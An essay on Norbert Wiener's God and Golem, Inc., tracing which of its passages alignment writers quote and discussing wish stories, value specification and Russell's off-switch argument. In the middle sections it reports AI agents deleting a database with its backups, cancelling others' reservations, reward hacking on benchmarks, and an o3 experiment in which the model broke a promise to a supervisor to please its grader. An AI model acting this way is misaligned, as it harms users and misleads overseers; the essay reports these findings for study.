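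Pages 21–22 of Wiener's book contain a reply to this, though he does not present it as one. He grants that in one sense the designer built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but this doesn't mean the designer foresaw every habit the machine would acquire. Wiener argues that if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have beaten his own program easily, yet for a considerable period it beat him.

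Samuel's argument also works much better against the jinni, which has a will of its own, than against the paw, which may have none. The paw is dangerous even if everything it does follows from what the father asked for. In Samuel's terms, the son's death would be a subsidiary intention, a step towards the £200. The father never intended it, but it follows from his wish by a rule that counts only the money. Samuel may have been right that machines do not rebel, but a machine that granted wishes this way would do a family the same harm without rebelling.

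Wiener did not change his mind, since he had already written in a 1952 paper that the dangers of the machine were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which also describes the paw well. Samuel (1981), commenting on that paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, thought it more level-headed than Wiener's later views. He wrote that Wiener had since developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified.

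### Machines that can guess what people mean

A better objection today is that language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, have learned much of what people leave unsaid, whereas Wiener's game-playing machine had only its score to guide it. Someone who asks a language model how to raise £200 can expect to hear about loans and selling furniture, without having to add that the son should live. If machines take requests literally only because they don't know what people mean, much of the problem has gone.

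The security expert Schneier and the computer scientist Raghavan distinguish two ways an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, can go wrong. It can misread the request, as when someone asks for coffee and the agent buys a coffee plantation. Or it can get the user the right thing but damage other things in the process. They call the first kind of agent a Dionysus genie, after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, and the second a golem genie. Making agents better at guessing what users mean helps mainly with the first kind.

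Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe some everyday incidents. In April 2026, an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent, in an incident reported in August, got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They say that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. That seems too strong, and the gym incident can be explained without it. The user got the place they wanted, and an agent could correctly infer that the other members wanted theirs but give that no weight.

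Their proposed "genie coefficient" measures the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Testers would give agents realistic tasks that include tempting misreadings and shortcuts, and would weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also have to penalise stalling, since an agent that refused every job would otherwise get a perfect score. The measure is still only a proposal, and it relies on human judgment, as Wiener's translation system does.

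Researchers already measure part of this gap as reward hacking, or scoring well on a test in ways the designers did not want. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in them, and judged 57.1 per cent of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the figure by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid.

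Other tests find much less reward hacking. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ran from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, and a decline over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. The rates depend heavily on the models and on how tempting the test is, so they don't show how often agents reward hack in ordinary use. But misunderstanding does not explain the behaviour of the agents in *BAITBENCH* that recognised their own work as invalid.

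In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards even when its developers want something else. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's work during training. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.

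Each copy then had a programming job in which it promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 per cent when they said it wanted honesty. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had also broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the important result is the fall to 9 per cent. It usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would score well, and the wishes of OpenAI's leaders had much less effect.

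This is one training run, with planted beliefs and without the safety training that might have changed the result, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. It does expose a weakness in Wiener's remedy, which is that putting a critic inside the system makes the critic's approval a new criterion of merit. A learning machine can pursue that approval as literally as it pursues winning at checkers. Using an expert translator as the critic, as Wiener suggests, is safe only as long as the machine has no easier way to get the translator's approval than translating well.

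## Which parts of the book do writers on AI cite?

Crichton, a Harvard student who later wrote *Jurassic Park*, complained in one of the first reviews of *God and Golem, Inc.*, in 1964, that Wiener treated religion "only secondarily" despite his stated aim, and cared mainly about the practical problems of living with machines. Crichton's list of the book's attractions includes learning machines, failsafe programs and "ethics in the age of automation", but not simony or sorcery. Frazier's two-page review, *God and Golem, Inc. Norbert Wiener* (1965), appeared in *The Journal of Religion*, but writers on AI have mostly read the book as Crichton did.

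### The sentence from 1960

Writers on alignment often quote Wiener, usually his sentence about "the purpose put into the machine". That sentence comes from his 1960 *Science* article and does not appear in the book. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), a paper on building ethics into machines, quotes it in full as an early description of the value alignment problem. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, also quotes it in full and credits Wiener with starting the concern. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that calls Wiener the original AI doomer, relies on the same article and the 1959 speech behind it.

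Gabriel and Ghazavi quote a shorter version of Wiener's sentence in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), as Gabriel had in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). It has "interfere effectively" where Wiener wrote "efficiently interfere", which is harmless. The cut does slight harm, since it removes Wiener's explanation that nobody can interfere because the machine acts too fast for people to get the information they need in time. Readers of the shorter version get only the advice to choose the purpose well, whereas the full sentence might also lead them to consider slowing the machine down or making it report more often.

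The sentence is probably popular because it doesn't mention magic, God or the bomb, so it is easy to quote on its own. The rest of the article is harder to quote in isolation. A contributor to an online forum about AI risk, struck by how closely the article matched the forum's own discussions of badly stated wishes, also picked out a passage about slaves. Wiener writes there that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

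The computer scientist Stuart Russell took the title of his essay *The Purpose Put into the Machine* from the famous 1960 sentence. The essay appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of responses to *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Russell begins with one sentence about the people who own the machines, saying that Wiener expected human elites to use machines, and organisations run like them, to turn most other people into "cogs and levers and rods". He then discusses the difficulty of stating objectives correctly, quotes Wiener on the jinni, and names the problem in the 1960 sentence as the source of the existential risk from superintelligent AI, the danger that machines far more capable than people could end human civilisation.

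In the same collection, the psychologist Steven Pinker focuses more on Wiener's moral tone, though he probably doesn't mean to compliment it. He calls the 1950 book an early example of "tech prophecy", in the Old Testament sense of warning one's contemporaries that they will suffer catastrophe as punishment for their decadence.

### The wish stories

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a popular history of AI alignment. Jorge Arango, in an overview with the same title, says the book evokes the sorcerer's apprentice, with humanity in the role Mickey Mouse plays in Disney's *Fantasia*. Christian also discussed the book in the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute's podcast episode *Aligning AI with our values* (2021), whose notes list Wiener's 1960 article about seven minutes in and the apprentice a minute later.

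Christian does care who gets hurt. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, he argued that research on the fairness and accountability of present-day systems and research on the safety of future AI were "part of the same project". About half of the people he tried this argument on disagreed. One of his examples is software that makes parole recommendations. He said both kinds of research aim to make machine-learning systems do what we want. That describes a system whose owners got it wrong, but it poorly describes one that does exactly what its owners want at other people's expense, which is Wiener's subject on pp. 52–55.

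The writer Samuel Arbesman cites the book directly, and notes that Christian also traces these concerns to it in his own book. He says that Wiener's discussion of aligning machines begins with "The Monkey's Paw" on p. 58, so his account starts after the passages on simony, the gadget worshiper and the firing squad. He retells the story, quotes the passage on the war game (p. 60), and ends with Wiener's question of whether we can trust an "inexorable machine" when we have to ask it the right questions in advance and don't fully understand how it will answer them (pp. 68–69). Maria Popova quotes much of the same passage in The Marginalian's *Moral Wisdom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), along with Wiener's warning that the future will not be a "comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us.

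In the book, those lines follow a story about doctors that neither Arbesman nor Popova mentions. Wiener had been to dinner with a group of doctors, including a Nobel laureate, who thought that medicine might one day defeat old age (pp. 66–67). He found the idea terrifying, above all for the doctors. He thought humanity could not last long if everybody lived on indefinitely, so doctors would have to decide when to stop prolonging a life for almost every death instead of a few. Patients might come to see their doctor as their "ultimate executioner" (p. 68). Wiener then asks what happens when people let a machine make such decisions. The passage is partly about misunderstanding a machine and partly about who is responsible for letting somebody die, and leaving out the doctors removes the second subject.

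Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and for some years Wiener's colleague at MIT, came closer to Wiener's whole argument in his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. He warned against trying to escape "the responsibility of understanding exactly how our wishes will be realized", and gave Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw as examples. He expected people to build programs that make themselves increasingly powerful, partly to gain power and partly to avoid working out what they want. Wiener's gadget worshiper has much the same motives. But by "responsibility" Minsky meant a duty to find out beforehand, while Wiener was also thinking of people who want to avoid blame afterwards. Minsky mentions several novels and films in his warning, but not Wiener.

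More recent writers often tell such stories without mentioning Wiener or the monkey's paw. Raghavan and Schneier's 2026 essays on AI genies do not name him. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains badly specified goals with King Midas and with an imaginary AI that turns the whole universe, including people, into paperclips. The paper treats Midas's fault as technical, because the goal "maximize gold production" left out his family. Since Midas was greedy, his story could also have made Wiener's moral point.

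### The pages on sorcery

Seven searches of the web and of research preprints for the wording of the simony passage found no writer on alignment who quotes it. Such searches miss a good deal, especially in printed books, so somebody may well have quoted it, but it isn't one of the standard quotations.

Writers who use Wiener's moral argument mostly focus on points other than the comparison with simony and sorcery. *Cybernetics (God and Golem)* (2012), a post on the blog Jewish Philosophy Place, highlights his criticism of gadget worshipers. The journalist Doug Hill, in Technology and Society, focuses more on the owners and managers who might use intelligent machines to eliminate or demean jobs. He quotes Wiener's remark in the 1950 book that people with a "power complex" find "the mechanization of man" an easy way to realise their ambitions. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine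 (2015) summarises, in terms very close to p. 52, Wiener's demand that new technologies benefit all humankind and not serve "profit, power or personal gain". Another article in the same magazine (2017) discusses his complaint that modern weapons shield the people who use them from the horrors their victims experience, which is close to his point about the firing squad.

Ambrus's 2020 article on Facebook and the golem makes the most use of the religious argument. Ambrus compares Facebook's founders to Wiener's God, who plays a real game against his own creature and may lose it. Ambrus cites the simony pages on the abuse of divine power, but doesn't use the word "simony". Ambrus also adapts the wish stories, suggesting that the masters of Facebook, while collecting information about everybody, might forget to tell their magic device to exclude the masters themselves. Ambrus insists that the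 company's leaders remain responsible, and reports the complaint that they shift blame to the users by calling Facebook merely a platform, but doesn't use Wiener's relevant remarks on p. 54 about placing responsibility elsewhere.

Urbanomic's excerpt misreads the charge of sorcery. It also presents Wiener's warnings as an early form of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This link is doubtful. The paw fits the thesis well enough, since it is powerful and indifferent to the family, but Wiener's remark about slaves counts against it. If complete intelligence excludes complete subservience, a fully intelligent machine could not have perfect obedience as its goal.

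Elkus, in *The Varieties of the Technological Control Problem*, a long essay on what it means to control technology, uses both the contest with the Devil and the wish stories. Sorted by page, the borrowings look like this:

| Pages | Subject | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 | God's contest with the Devil | Ambrus, Elkus |
| 47–49 | The old blame for sorcery | Ambrus, Urbanomic |
| 50–52 | The Host, simony and sorcery | Ambrus, MIT Technology Review |
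| 53–55 | The gadget worshiper | Nemenyi, Jewish Philosophy Place |
| 56–60 | The wish stories and the war game | Ambrus, Arbesman, Elkus, Urbanomic |
| 68–69 | The inexorable machine and the hammock | Arbesman, The Marginalian, Nemenyi |

### Who pays for the wish

Elkus also objects that the wish stories take the designer's point of view, and he asks who the designer is and whether his intentions were innocent. His counterexample is Jessica, a poor teenager in a story by a computer-security writer. She has an old laptop, can't afford antivirus software, and doesn't know that the machine is recording her through its camera and microphone. Elkus blames this partly on the history of computer security, which developed to protect armies and large organisations and still produces tools too complicated for people like her. Perhaps nobody meant to fail Jessica, but the people who designed the tools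 were not the ones harmed.

Elkus is not quite right about the point of view. The apprentice uses his master's spell, and Jacobs's couple are the third owners of a paw that somebody else enchanted, so they are all users. In these stories, the person who makes the wish suffers for it. An owner who gets rich by ruining his town doesn't fit this pattern, because nothing goes wrong for him. A reader who knows Wiener only through the monkey's paw will tend to see every bad outcome as a mistake, and to look for whoever worded the instructions badly instead of whoever made money.

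Even writers who retell the monkey's paw story can leave out its one hint about who is answerable for the son's death. In Wiener's version, the company offers the £200 "without recognizing any responsibility in the matter" (p. 59). In Arbesman's, it pays the money as thanks for the son's services. Jacobs's original has both the thanks and the denial, and Arbesman was only summarising. But the denial matters more to Wiener's argument because, even if the paw arranged the death, the son died in a factory whose owners admitted no responsibility.

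Elkus writes that Wiener anticipated questions about the designer's motives but did not place them "front and center". In *God and Golem, Inc.*, however, Wiener raises them a few pages before he discusses W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", though he does not illustrate them with as good a story.

### The case for quoting only the wishes

Alignment researchers have good reason to prefer the wish stories, because they can study a badly specified goal without first agreeing on which purposes are base. Wiblin and Harris mention a learning agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a destination but rode in circles because it did better that way. A general and a pacifist would both call that a failure and could both check whether a new training method fixed it, but they would not agree on a test for base purposes. Elkus quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued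 in 1973 that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity.

In his later work *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from what people do. Under certain assumptions, such a machine never loses by letting its owner switch it off, and often gains. To take invented figures, suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it shows him the plan first, and he stops it whenever it would harm him, the expected value is 6 − 0 = 6.

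This calculation gives the same result whatever the plan is for. It applies equally to a hospital that wants to cure people and a factory owner who wants to ruin his town, provided each can recognise a suitable plan. This makes the result widely useful, but it also means that the machine would be just as obedient to Wiener's sorcerer.

Russell acknowledges this gap. His paper lists among the unsolved problems how a machine should make decisions that affect several people, and what it should do about "the preferences of evil individuals". For the latter, he cites a 1977 article by the economist John Harsanyi, published thirteen years after Wiener's book. Gabriel and Ghazavi also point out that most technical work on alignment deals with one person and one machine, and they ask for more thought about whole societies.
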